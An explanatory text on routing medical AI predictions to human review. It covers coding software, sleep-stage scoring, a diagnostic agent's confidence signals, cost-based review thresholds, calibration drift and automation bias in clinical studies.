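Desmond and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants could tell when the predictions were wrong. Another possible explanation is that the two models' lists of five suggestions, which people chose from, were more alike than their first choices. The correct category was on the weaker model's list 86% of the time and on the stronger model's list 94% of the time. The questions were also easy for a layperson to understand, such as one about calls dropping on the drive to work.

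Suppose the software groups 40 mentions of "MS" from different patients and proposes multiple sclerosis for all of them. Checking each mention takes five seconds, so checking all 40 takes 200 seconds. To judge whether a batch action is safe, a coder instead checks five at random. If all five mean multiple sclerosis, she labels the whole group with one action. If she finds an exception, she goes through all 40 and labels them correctly.

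| Mentions that really mean mitral stenosis | Chance that she sees no exception | Average time | Average number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 40 | 88% | 47 seconds | 0.9 |
| 4 of 40 | 57% | 100 seconds | 2.3 |
| 16 of 40 | 6% | 189 seconds | 1.0 |

The batch action saves most of the coding time when the group is nearly uniform, as it might be in letters from a neurology clinic. When the group is thoroughly mixed, the coder almost always notices the mix, and the tool saves her very little time. The group with four exceptions produces the most wrong labels because it looks uniform more than half the time. Showing her the five mentions with the least typical surrounding text, instead of five at random, would help if the software can identify them.

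Groups taken from a single patient's note are usually safer, since the note of a patient with mitral stenosis may well use "MS" several times with the same meaning. But "MS" could also stand for mental status in the examination section. The platform allows for this by proposing the repeated label and letting the user decide whether to accept it each time. This takes longer than a true batch action, and users may come to accept the repeats without reading them.

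### The Mayo Clinic's automatic coder

The Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, has indexed its patients' diagnoses for research since the early 1900s. In 2002, it began using a program that assigns codes automatically and decides which of them people must check. This is case routing, although the unit is a single diagnosis and not a whole patient. Pakhomov, Buntrock and Chute (2006) describe the program in *Automating the Assignment of Diagnosis Codes to Patient Encounters*. It draws on a database of 22 million entries that people had coded by hand, and assigns a code in one of three ways:

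1. If the text of the diagnosis matches a frequent example in the database, the program uses that example's code, and nobody reviews it.
2. If the text matches only infrequent examples, the program uses their code, and a person reviews it.
3. For the rest, a simple statistical classifier chooses a code, and a person reviews it.

There are three levels of certainty but only two tiers of checking. Both groups of less certain codes go to manual review.

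| Source of the code | Share of entries | Precision | Recall | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent example | At least 48% | 98.0% | 98.3% | No |
| Infrequent example | 34% | 90.1% | 95.6% | Yes |
| Classifier | 18% | 58.5% (measure not named) | – | Yes |

These are macro-averages, meaning that the researchers calculated the measure for each code and then averaged over the codes. A rare code therefore counts as much as a common one, so 98% precision doesn't mean that 98% of entries are right. As a rough illustration, suppose the first figure in each row were the share of correct entries. Of 10,000 diagnoses, about 100 would then have a wrong code that nobody reviewed, and about 1,080 would have a wrong code that went to a reviewer. Reviewers could skip almost half of the entries and still see more than 90% of the errors, though they would have to catch them.

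The claim that the program codes "over two thirds" of diagnoses automatically and accurately is easy to misread, because the first two groups together make up 82% of entries but the second group still goes to a reviewer.

The unreviewed tier works much like a batch action that extends over time. The program applies coders' past decisions about what a phrase means to later patients whose doctors use the same words. This is sensible for most common phrases. But if coders regularly gave a phrase the wrong code, the program would repeat the error, and a test that used their work as the standard would count it as correct.

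Coders also disagree with one another. In *Leveraging Electronic Health Records in International Humanitarian Clinics for Population Health Research*, two coders each coded 8,460 visits to clinics in Mexico. In 23% of the visits, one assigned a single code and the other several. Comparing the software's codes with one coder's would therefore count some ordinary differences of judgement as software errors.

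### Fewer coders, and then too few

With the program, the Mayo Clinic went from 34 coders to seven verifiers. Skipping review for 48% of entries explains only part of that drop. If reviewing a code took as long as assigning one, the remaining 52% of entries would still need about 18 people. If the number of entries also stayed the same, each verifier handled about two and a half times as many as a coder had before. By this estimate, roughly 16 of the 27 posts saved came from entries that nobody checked, and 11 from faster work on the rest. Reviewers may have worked faster because the suggested codes helped or because they looked less carefully, and the staffing figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

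The arrangement behind this saving didn't last. *Comparison of Mayo Clinic Coding Systems* (St. Sauver, Buntrock and colleagues, 2010) reports that by 2009 the human review needed to keep the codes accurate was no longer feasible, because there were too many records and the clinic could not afford enough trained reviewers. The study used patients from 2004 partly because people had finished checking the codes through that year. The clinic was also considering other coding systems because its own relied on an old version of the ICD that most American institutions no longer used.

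If a hospital lacks the staff to check the uncertain codes that a router assigns to the review tier, those codes either wait or go into use unchecked, and the accuracy figures for the whole system no longer apply.

St. Sauver and colleagues also compared the Mayo codes with two alternatives. They read the notes of a random sample of 250 patients whom at least one of the three systems had coded as having Parkinsonism (the group of movement problems typical of Parkinson's disease). A hundred of the patients actually had it.

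| Codes | How the clinic produced them | True cases found | False cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo's own | Automatic coder, with people checking uncertain codes | 81 | 4 |
| ICD-9 | From the problem list, with human review for billing | 75 | 76 |
| SNOMED CT | Language software applied to the full note | 100 | 80 |

Searching by Mayo codes left researchers with by far the fewest irrelevant charts to read, but it missed 19 patients. For 12 of them, the note mentioned Parkinsonism but had no Mayo code for it. Checking uncertain codes can't fix these omissions, because there is no code to check. The fully automatic SNOMED CT system found everyone in the sample, but also returned 41 people who only had a relative with the condition or were caring for someone with it.

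The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review because the Mayo codes covered only the final diagnosis section, while the SNOMED CT codes covered the entire note. The sample also included no patients that all three systems had missed, so the perfect score for SNOMED CT may be too high.

### Computer-assisted and autonomous coding

Researchers proposed many other automatic coders, but few hospitals used them. In *Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2020) still describe practical use as rare. Commercial products have since developed in two directions. Computer-assisted coding suggests codes to a person, who makes the final choice. Autonomous coding processes some records without a human coder.

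Computer-assisted coding often gives the coder a long list of suggested codes, many of them wrong. Andrew Lockhart, who heads the coding-software company Fathom, told the trade magazine For The Record that coders sift through the suggestions and select or delete them, which he called "essentially a manual process". He has a commercial interest in autonomous coding, but the magazine also reports that computer-assisted coding takes coders' time and hasn't necessarily improved accuracy.

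Suppose the software suggests 20 codes for a hospital stay, of which 12 are right and eight are wrong, and misses three that belong in the record. The coder has to judge all 20, delete the eight wrong ones, which is extra work created by the software, and search the record for the missing three. In Levy's experiment, suggestions saved time only when more than about 71% were right, compared with 60% here. Coding and annotation are different tasks, so the threshold may not be exactly the same for coding. Still, hiding the weakest suggestions could make the coder faster. The long list may also distract her from the three missing codes.

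A coder can't always resolve a doubtful suggestion by reading only the sentence it came from. *An End-to-End Natural Language Processing Application* describes how hospital coders start with the discharge letter and sometimes also consult laboratory reports or procedure records. The study's system predicts how complex a case will be to code. A hospital could use this prediction to give difficult cases to experienced coders from the start, whatever the software's confidence in each code.

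Solventum (2024), which sells an autonomous coding system, recommends dividing the work much as the Mayo Clinic did in 2002. High-confidence, repetitive cases need no coder, while people review and complete records that fall below a confidence threshold. The company also advises hospitals to set up quality control. A 2025 study from Taiwan, *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, compared AI-assisted coding with manual coding to learn which clinical specialties suit it. Knowing this would let a hospital introduce automation one department at a time.

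Human review remains common even where the software could work alone. In 2026, Corti's developer guide *Encounter Diagnosis Coding* described the most common use of the company's software as producing codes and sending them to a person before submission. Solventum reports that one health system introduced autonomous coding at four facilities in August 2023 and chose to have coders review every visit that qualified for it. These are companies' accounts of their own products, so they are better evidence of how customers use the software than of its accuracy.

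Reviewing every qualified visit gives up most of the labour saving, but it lets the health system look for errors before it removes the reviewers. As with the cancer workups, though, counting the corrections won't show how many errors the coders missed.

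## Reviewing only uncertain predictions: sleep recordings and a diagnostic agent

The Mayo Clinic's coding program sent a diagnosis to a reviewer only when it found no frequent match among past examples. A similar design can direct a clinician to the doubtful parts of one long test. Sleep recordings suit this design well because scoring a single night takes hundreds of small decisions.

The patient sleeps with sensors that record brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. A physician or technician goes through the recording in 30-second stretches, called epochs, and assigns each to one of five stages: wake, REM (rapid-eye-movement) sleep, and N1, N2 and N3, which run from light to deep sleep. An eight-hour night has 960 epochs, and scoring them takes up to two hours.

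Human scorers often disagree about sleep stages. *Polysomnography in Transition* cites a meta-analysis that found an overall kappa of 0.76 for agreement between scorers, but only 0.24 for stage N1. A model trained on many physicians' labels therefore can't match all of them. For this reason, Bechny, Monachino and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice*, consider it imperative for the responsible physician to review the automatic scoring. They add that without a guide to the doubtful parts, the review might take as much work as scoring by hand.

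### A simulated review of uncertain epochs

Bechny and colleagues used U-Sleep, a neural network that gives each epoch a probability for each of the five sleep stages and predicts the most probable one. The simplest confidence score is the highest of the five probabilities. Because neural networks are often overconfident, the researchers trained a second network to estimate the probability U-Sleep had given to the stage the physician chose. For example, if U-Sleep gives an epoch probabilities of 0.70 for N2, 0.25 for N1 and 0.05 for wake, the second network should output 0.70 when the physician scored N2 and 0.25 when the physician scored N1. It estimates this from U-Sleep's output for that epoch and its neighbours, without seeing the physician's label.

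The area under the curve (AUC) is one measure of such a score. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. On recordings from the physicians whose labels had trained the model, the second network raised the AUC from 0.765 to 0.857. On recordings from two senior physicians whose labels were not used in training, the gains were smaller, from 0.824 to 0.856 and from 0.811 to 0.825.

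The researchers then calculated how many epochs a physician would have to review, starting with the least certain, to reach a given agreement:

| Test recordings | Kappa before review | Epochs reviewed for kappa 0.90 | Epochs reviewed for kappa 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 423, from a pool of more than 50 physicians | 0.75 | 25.6% | 41.5% |
| 1,966, from one senior physician | 0.78 | 18.8% | 32.9% |
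| 1,972, from another senior physician | 0.73 | 29.0% | 44.0% |

For an eight-hour night, 25.6% is about 246 epochs. But the review was simulated. The researchers replaced each flagged prediction with the label the physician had already given, so agreement could only rise. They also didn't measure time, and the flagged epochs may take more than a quarter of the scoring time if they are the hardest ones. All the recordings came from the same hospital in Bern, so the two senior physicians' labels test the method on new scorers but not on new equipment.

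The benefit of reviewing more epochs falls quickly. In the first set of recordings, U-Sleep's accuracy was 82.5%. Reviewing the least certain 16.5% of epochs would raise it to 90%, so U-Sleep had misclassified about 45% of those epochs. Reaching 95% would take another 15.7% of epochs, of which it had misclassified about 32%. Bechny and colleagues report that reviewing half of all epochs would catch about 90% of the errors. If so, only about 18% of the epochs reviewed after accuracy reached 95% would be misclassified, roughly the same as in a random sample.

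### When a technician did the review

Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, had a real technician review the uncertain epochs of 20 nights. Their algorithm used a single brain-wave channel, and they measured its uncertainty by Shannon entropy:

*S* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of stage *i*. Entropy is zero when one stage has all the probability and 2.32 bits when all five are equally likely. Two equally likely stages give exactly 1 bit, and the researchers flagged every epoch above that value. The technician could look at all the channels before, during and after a flagged epoch, but didn't see how the algorithm or the original human scorer had labelled it.

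Averaged over the 20 nights in the published table, the results were:

| Scoring | Mean kappa |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.55 |
| Algorithm with the technician's review | 0.54 |
| Algorithm with perfect review (simulated) | 0.83 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 0.28, which matches the simulated perfect review, not the technician's. With the technician's review, agreement rose on 11 nights, fell on seven and stayed the same on two. On one night, for a patient with severe sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing), agreement dropped from 0.55 to 0.15. Without that night, average agreement would have risen slightly, from 0.55 to 0.56.

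A careful technician could still have disagreed with the reference, which was another person's scoring, because epochs that are hard for an algorithm to score also tend to divide people. If the algorithm and the technician each match the reference on half of the flagged epochs, the review can change many labels without improving agreement. Kang and colleagues then restricted the review to uncertain epochs where the choice of stage mattered clinically, such as REM versus N3. This raised the mean to 0.64, but the restriction needs a new test because they chose it after seeing the first result.

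Entropy was also a poor signal of error for N1. Wrong predictions had higher average entropy than right ones overall (1.07 against 0.63 bits), but for N1 they had lower entropy (1.11 against 1.32 bits). For that stage, the technician was therefore more likely to see the algorithm's correct answers than its errors.

The review took an average of 27 minutes per night, which Kang and colleagues estimate is 60% less than full manual scoring. The saving was smaller for patients with severe apnoea, who most need a sleep study. The algorithm flagged 48% to 81% of their epochs for review, compared with 18% to 38% for healthy sleepers.

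### Disagreement among human scorers

Later work supports the idea that low confidence marks epochs on which people disagree. In *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024) compared a model with the majority view of five experts on 56 people with sleep apnoea. The 40% of epochs on which the model was least certain contained more than 80% of its disagreements with the experts. In another 50 recordings, made at home and each scored by ten experts, the model flagged more than half of the epochs on which the experts were most divided. As in the study by Bechny and colleagues, nobody rescored the flagged epochs.

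A single reviewer's correction of an uncertain epoch is only another opinion. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* reports two recordings in which the model had low to moderate confidence and agreed poorly with the first human scorer (kappas of 0.26 and 0.32). When a second person rescored them, agreement with the model rose by 0.24 and 0.23. Much of the model's apparent error on these recordings therefore depended on who had scored them.

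High agreement after review can be misleading too. *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* lists an earlier study in which two experts scoring independently had a kappa of 0.68. When two experts each checked the automatic system's output instead, their agreement was 0.991. They may have changed very little of that output, and the same may be true of the readers who agreed perfectly on Ki67 with AI help.

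### Answer consistency in a diagnostic agent

A sleep model gives a probability for each stage, which can serve as a starting point for a confidence score. A language model writes its diagnosis in words, so developers have to decide how to measure its confidence. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps. "On-premise" means the agent runs on the hospital's own computers, so patient data don't have to leave the building.

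The agent questions a simulated patient, played by another language model, and requests examination findings and test results from the patient's record. It then gives a single diagnosis with its reasoning. The main test used 551 past cases from one American medical centre, covering seven conditions such as appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. The agent diagnosed 499 of them (90.6%) correctly.

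For the consistency signal, the agent works through each case five times from the beginning. A separate program turns each diagnosis into a list of numbers, **e**, that represents its meaning, so similar diagnoses have similar lists. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

*C* = 2/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

Five runs give ten pairs. Suppose four runs produce "acute appendicitis" and one produces "diverticulitis", and the similarity between the two terms is 0.6. Six pairs score 1 and four score 0.6, so *C* is 0.84. At a threshold of 0.90, this case would go to a clinician.

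The other signal is the model's own probability for the words of its diagnosis. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a probability as it goes. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

If a diagnosis has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70, the score is about 0.88. Zhang and colleagues average this score over the five runs. It measures how predictable the words were given everything before them in the run. If the agent's earlier reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, the final words may still be very predictable. A new run can reach a different diagnosis, which probably explains why consistency was the better signal, with an AUC of 0.860 against 0.747.

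| Rule for keeping a case from review | Cases kept | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.90 | 272 (49.4%) | 98.9% |
| Probability of at least 0.98 | about 124 (22.5%) | 97.6% |
| Keep every case | 551 (100%) | 90.6% |

Both selective rules let through about three errors, but the consistency rule covered more than twice as many cases. The difference in accuracy is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Assuming three errors each, they are roughly 96.8% to 99.6% for the consistency rule and 93.1% to 99.2% for the probability rule.

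Zhang and colleagues simulated the triage by sorting past cases by their scores and counting the errors on each side of the threshold. No clinician reviewed the 279 cases below it, so the study did not measure the accuracy of the agent and clinicians working together. The agent's diagnosis was right in 230 of those cases and wrong in 49. A reviewer who saw the diagnoses would therefore find nearly five right ones for every wrong one, and might be tempted to go along with them.

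The 98.9% figure also depends on how the answers were judged. Another language model compared each diagnosis with the one in the hospital's records. On 181 cases that physicians also assessed, this model agreed with them 92.3% of the time. The 7.7% disagreement rate is much larger than the 1.1% error rate among the cases not sent for review, so a few different verdicts could change that error rate considerably. The hospital's record was sometimes wrong. In one case, the agent consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, in line with the radiology report. The record said diverticulitis because the coding system had no separate code for epiploic appendagitis.

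### Choosing between accuracy and coverage

In Zhang's study, running each case more times at the same threshold of 0.90 raised accuracy and lowered coverage. Three runs per case gave 97.5% accuracy on 51.7% of cases, with seven errors, while ten runs gave 99.6% on 46.3%, with one error. Five runs use about five times as much computing power as one.

Running the agent more times can't remove an error that it makes every time. In a second test on 990 published case reports, which were harder and more varied, it repeatedly diagnosed multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. The agent used a different language model in this test and was right on 72.2% of all cases. At the best threshold tried, 32.0% of cases would skip review, and accuracy on those cases was 89.9%, so about one in ten of their diagnoses would still be wrong.

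The average accuracy above a threshold is also a poor guide to where the threshold should be. In the first set of sleep recordings, reviewing 32.2% of epochs would bring total accuracy to 95%. The remaining errors would be 5% of all epochs, or about 7% of the unreviewed ones. But about 18% of the epochs next in line for review are wrong. Whether to review them depends on that higher error rate, and on how the harm of an error compares with the effort of a review.

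### Deriving the tiers from costs

An example with invented costs shows how to place the thresholds for three tiers. Let an error that reaches the patient cost 100, a quick check 0.5 and a full review 5 in all. Suppose that the quick check catches 60% of errors, that correcting a caught error costs nothing extra, and that a full review catches every error. If the confidence is well calibrated, the chance of an error is *e* = 1 − confidence, and the expected costs per case are:

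- Release without review: 100*e*
- Quick check: 0.5 + 40*e*
- Full review: 5

The quick check costs 40*e* on top of its price because 40% of errors get past it. For three levels of confidence, this gives:

| Confidence | Release | Quick check | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | **0.2** | 0.58 | 5 |
| 97% | 3 | **1.7** | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 8.5 | **5** |

Each threshold is the confidence at which two options are equally good. Release and quick check are equal when 60*e* = 0.5, a confidence of 99.2%. Quick check and full review are equal when 40*e* = 4.5, a confidence of 88.8%. The system should therefore release predictions above 99.2%, send those between 88.8% and 99.2% to a quick check, and send the rest to full review.

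In general, let *L* be the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a quick check, *r* the cost of a full review and *d* the share of errors that the quick check catches. Then the release threshold is at *e* = *c*/(*dL*) and the review threshold at *e* = (*r* − *c*)/((1 − *d*)*L*). The result depends strongly on *d*:

| Errors caught by the quick check | Release | Quick check | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
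| 60% | Above 99.2% | 88.8%–99.2% | Below 88.8% |
| 20% | Above 97.5% | 94.4%–97.5% | Below 94.4% |
| 10% or less | Above 95% | Never | Below 95% |

A poor check shrinks the middle tier from both ends, because the check is no longer worth doing on fairly safe predictions and no longer gives enough protection on riskier ones. Whatever the cost of an error, the tier exists only if *d* is greater than *c*/*r*. Here the quick check costs a tenth of a full review, so it has to catch more than a tenth of the errors.

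A hospital has to measure *d*, for example by planting known errors, as with the cancer workups, and test the assumption that full review catches every error. If full review misses 10% of errors, its cost becomes 5 + 10*e*, and the boundary between quick check and full review falls from 88.8% to 85%. If it catches no more errors than the quick check, full review is never the better choice. The assumption can fail badly. The technician in Kang's study spent nearly half an hour per night without improving average agreement.

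The cost of an error also varies. Kang and colleagues point out that telling wake from sleep may be enough to diagnose sleep apnoea, while a diagnosis of narcolepsy needs accurate detection of REM sleep. If an error costs only 20, the release threshold falls to 95.8% and the quick check extends down to 43.8%. The same recording could therefore need different thresholds depending on the question the doctor wants to answer.

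These thresholds are probabilities that a diagnosis is correct, not raw consistency scores. Diagnoses with a consistency score of 0.90 or higher were correct 98.9% of the time, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being correct. A hospital would have to measure how often diagnoses at each consistency score are correct before using the bands.

### Learning to defer

Confidence thresholds reflect the model's likely errors, but the best choice of which cases to hand over also depends on the clinician's likely errors. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2019 that good automation requires estimating both. In an approach called learning to defer, the system makes both estimates for each case and hands it over only when the clinician is likely to do better.

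Suppose two types of case have the error rates below, and again let an error cost 100 and a review cost 5. The clinician in this example makes mistakes, so the cost of deferring a case includes the cost of those mistakes.

| Type of case | Model's error rate | Clinician's error rate | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the clinician decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3% | 10 | 8 |
| B | 30% | 35% | 30 | 40 |

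A system that defers every prediction below 80% confidence would keep type A and defer type B, at a total cost of 50 for one case of each. A system that compares the model's error rate with the clinician's for each type would defer type A and keep type B, at a total cost of 38. The model is less confident about type B than about type A, but the clinician gets type B wrong even more often than the model does.

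This could matter for sleep scoring, where people and the algorithm do worst on some of the same epochs. But such a system couldn't be trained on the data that Bechny and colleagues used. Each recording had only one physician's labels, which served as the correct answers, so the physician's errors couldn't be measured. Measuring human error requires the reviewers' own answers and a separate reference to compare them with, such as the majority view of five experts. The reviewers' error rates may also change once they see only difficult cases.

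CoDoC, a system from 2023, is a well-known example of deferral in medical imaging. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, describe it as relying entirely on the AI when the AI is confident and entirely on clinicians when it isn't. They object that some decisions need a human even when the AI is confident, because a mistake would be too serious. The objection is weaker if the routing rule penalizes serious mistakes more heavily, but then someone has to set the penalty. This matters for Type B, where the option with the lowest calculated penalty is to let a model that is wrong 30% of the time decide alone. A hospital might reasonably want the clinician and the model to work on such cases together.

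### Delegated autonomy

Jia and colleagues propose a system they call autonomous decision support, which has three pathways: the AI decides alone, the clinician decides without the AI's prediction, or the clinician decides with it. The choice of pathway depends on the type of task, the patient's clinical context, the seriousness of the decision, the AI's confidence, the AI's known weaknesses and the clinicians' known weaknesses.

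Their example is COBIx, a tool that classifies samples of bowel tissue as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. About 30% to 40% of such samples are normal. The proposed routing works roughly like this:

1. If the slide is blurred or shows the wrong tissue, a pathologist reads it without the AI.
2. If the patient may have a disease that the model never learned, for example because of an earlier transplant, a pathologist makes the diagnosis.
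3. If the AI is confident that the sample is normal, and the doctor who took it also saw a normal bowel through the endoscope, the system could issue the report by itself.
4. If the AI is confident that the sample is normal but the doctor saw something abnormal, a pathologist reviews it.
5. If the AI is confident that the sample is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the AI's prediction.
6. If the AI isn't confident, a pathologist reviews the sample and can ask to see the prediction.

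The endoscopy report adds information that the model doesn't have. Suppose the AI confidently calls 1,000 samples normal and is wrong about ten. If the endoscope showed something abnormal in eight of those ten patients and in 100 of the other 990, the system would send 108 more reports for review and release the remaining 892, two of them wrong. Accuracy among released reports would rise from 99.0% to 99.8%. With the invented costs above, this would move the group from the quick-check band into the release band.

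In the last step of the routing, the pathologist has some choice within the tier the system assigned. She can ask for the prediction at once or form her own view first, which could reduce automation bias.

COBIx exists, but Jia and colleagues only propose this way of using it and report no test of the routing. They also leave clinicians' known weaknesses out of the example because these are variable and poorly defined for bowel samples. Learning to defer depends on that information, so leaving it out avoids a difficult measurement but loses part of the possible benefit.

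They also warn that the share of cases removed from a pathologist's list overstates the time saved. If 35% of samples are normal and take two minutes each, while the others take eight (both times are invented), releasing every normal sample saves only about 12% of the reading time. Pathologists would also see fewer normal samples, which could make it harder for trainees to learn what normal looks like and might lead experienced readers to overdiagnose disease.

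A person who checks every AI output can also be blamed for errors they had no good way to detect, which Jia and colleagues call being a "liability sink". The frontline clinician would not bear this risk in cases the AI decides alone, but it could pass to clinicians at the manufacturer who audit the released reports.

### When calibration fails on new patients

Every threshold in these designs assumes that predictions with a given score will be right as often for new patients as they were in testing. Suppose a hospital releases predictions with an average confidence of 99.5%, but only 95% of them are right because the scanner or the mix of patients has changed. With the costs above, these cases belong in the quick-check tier, but the system still releases them because their confidence scores are high.

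A model can also become too uncertain. Rusanen and colleagues trained their model on standard hospital recordings and then used it on home recordings from electrodes on the forehead. Under the same definition of uncertainty, a median of 2.4% of epochs were uncertain based on the ten experts' scores, compared with 10.3% based on the model's. The researchers think the unfamiliar signals may explain the difference. Excess caution wastes time, but staff will notice the extra work, whereas nobody reviews the cases that an overconfident model fails to flag.

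Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced the more dangerous kind of failure by withholding the medical history from the simulated patient, which then made up unreliable answers. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also dropped sharply, so a fixed consistency threshold would have sent more cases to review. The probability score fell much less, and for pneumonia it rose and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy declined.

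Both scores still ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones about as well as before. Good ranking is enough for a hospital that always reviews the least certain 30% of cases, but a hospital that releases everything above a fixed score also needs calibration. However, if the model becomes worse on all patients, reviewing a fixed share keeps the reviewers' workload the same while more errors get through. Rusanen and colleagues add that a fixed share is the same for easy and difficult recordings, and suggest letting the technician adjust the sensitivity for each one.

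A software update could change who gets a review, even if the patients and the threshold stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the program that compares the meaning of diagnoses, the share of cases with a consistency of at least 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. A shift in the scores would cause a similar problem in breast screening, where a threshold can decide how many radiologists read a mammogram.

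A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident for one group. Suppose predictions with 99.5% confidence are right for 99.9% of patients under 65 and 98.3% of older patients, and a quarter of the patients are older. The average is still 99.5%, but by the cost calculation the older patients' predictions should have had a quick check. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in older age groups on both of their sets of hospital cases. They couldn't tell whether this came from the model, the records or the difficulty of the cases.

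A hospital can recalibrate the scores on its own patients before releasing results, but it also has to keep checking a random sample of released cases. If 99.5% of released predictions are correct, as intended, a full review of 100 sampled cases will find no errors about 61% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 95%, the review will find about five errors on average, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%, provided the reviewers recognise the errors.

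## Deciding when to show advice: knee MRI and primary care

When a system sends an uncertain case to a clinician, it can show her the model's prediction or hide it. A correct prediction may prevent a mistake, but a wrong one may lead her away from the right answer. In a 2023 laboratory experiment, researchers counted how often each happened with knee scans and used the results to work out which predictions to hide.

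Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals judged from knee MRI scans whether each of 200 anterior cruciate ligaments had ruptured. They read every scan with and without AI help, two weeks apart and in random order. When they had help, the screen showed the AI's diagnosis, its confidence as a percentage and a matching colour. The researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI completely, especially when its confidence was low.

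| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 sports medicine specialists | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 16 trainees in sports medicine | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| 15 other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| All 40 | 87.2% | 96.4% |

The AI diagnosed about 91% of the scans correctly, and clinicians with AI help did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

### Measuring automation bias

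The researchers counted a reading as automation bias if the clinician was right without the AI but wrong when shown an incorrect AI diagnosis. This happened in 132 of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings. In another 833, the clinician was wrong without the AI but right when shown a correct AI diagnosis.

The 132 readings can look negligible or alarming, depending on the comparison. They make up:

- 1.7% of all readings with help
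- 45.5% of the 290 errors that clinicians still made with help
- about 24% of the readings where the AI was wrong and the clinician was right without it.

The 24% is the better measure of how easily wrong advice misleads people, because the 45.5% also depends on how many other errors remain. If AI help had prevented all the other errors, automation bias would account for 100% of the remaining errors, even though wrong advice had misled no more people.

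All three figures assume that a clinician's answer without AI is the one she would otherwise have given. But people can read a hard scan differently on different days. When the clinician and the AI were each wrong on their own, the clinician still gave the right answer in more than a third of the readings with help, against the AI's advice. Some of the 132 answers may likewise have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. Comparing overall accuracy largely avoids this problem, because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel out:

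| AI's diagnosis | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right (91% of readings) | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong (9% of readings) | 77% | 67% |

The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them, so a hospital can't find out how common automation bias is by asking its staff.

### Hiding the advice most likely to mislead

The AI's raw output was a number from 0 to 1 for the chance of a rupture. Most of the cases in which the AI misled clinicians had outputs between about 0.05 and 0.53, where the screen showed a confidence of 25%. In earlier tests, diagnoses with that label had been wrong three times out of four, so they were evidence for the opposite diagnosis. Yet clinicians were less accurate in this range with the AI than without it. Like the annotators who ignored confidence flags, they didn't make good use of the warning.

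The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted whether a clinician would be misled, unaffected or corrected. Its inputs were the AI's output, the clinician's group and the difficulty of the scan, measured by how many of the 40 clinicians got it wrong without help. At outputs between 0.10 and 0.88, the AI was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis in this range, which contained 16 of the 200 scans.

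| | All diagnoses shown | 16 diagnoses hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians misled | 132 | 77 |
| Clinicians corrected | 833 | 806 |
| All errors | 290 | 265 |

Automation bias falls by 41.7%, but accuracy rises only from 96.4% to 96.7%.

The researchers calculated this gain without having any clinicians use the rule. For the 16 scans in the range, they used the answers that the clinicians had given without AI. They chose the range and estimated its benefit from the same readings, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new scans. With so few scans in the range, a few unusual ones could have determined the result.

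The calculation also assumes that hiding a diagnosis has no effect of its own. In practice, clinicians might learn that the AI's diagnoses are hidden on hard scans and look at those scans more carefully. They might also assume that any diagnosis shown is safe and check it less. Even in the calculation, more than half of the cases in which clinicians were misled remain, because they involved wrong diagnoses outside the hidden range.

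### A tool with three levels of interruption

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes.

In 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get this advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from that period. They judged that 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) contained harmful advice. In 67 of those cases (58%), the clinician's final notes wholly or partly reflected the harmful advice. The reviewers also had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' original notes, but the tool helped reduce a risk in only 118 consultations,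 about a fifth as many. The model had addressed most or all of the problems in the original notes 97% of the time, so a lack of good advice doesn't explain why the tool didn't reduce risk more often. Follow-up found no patients hurt by the harmful advice.

Penda's own audit of 100 early cases had found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool changed between the two reviews.

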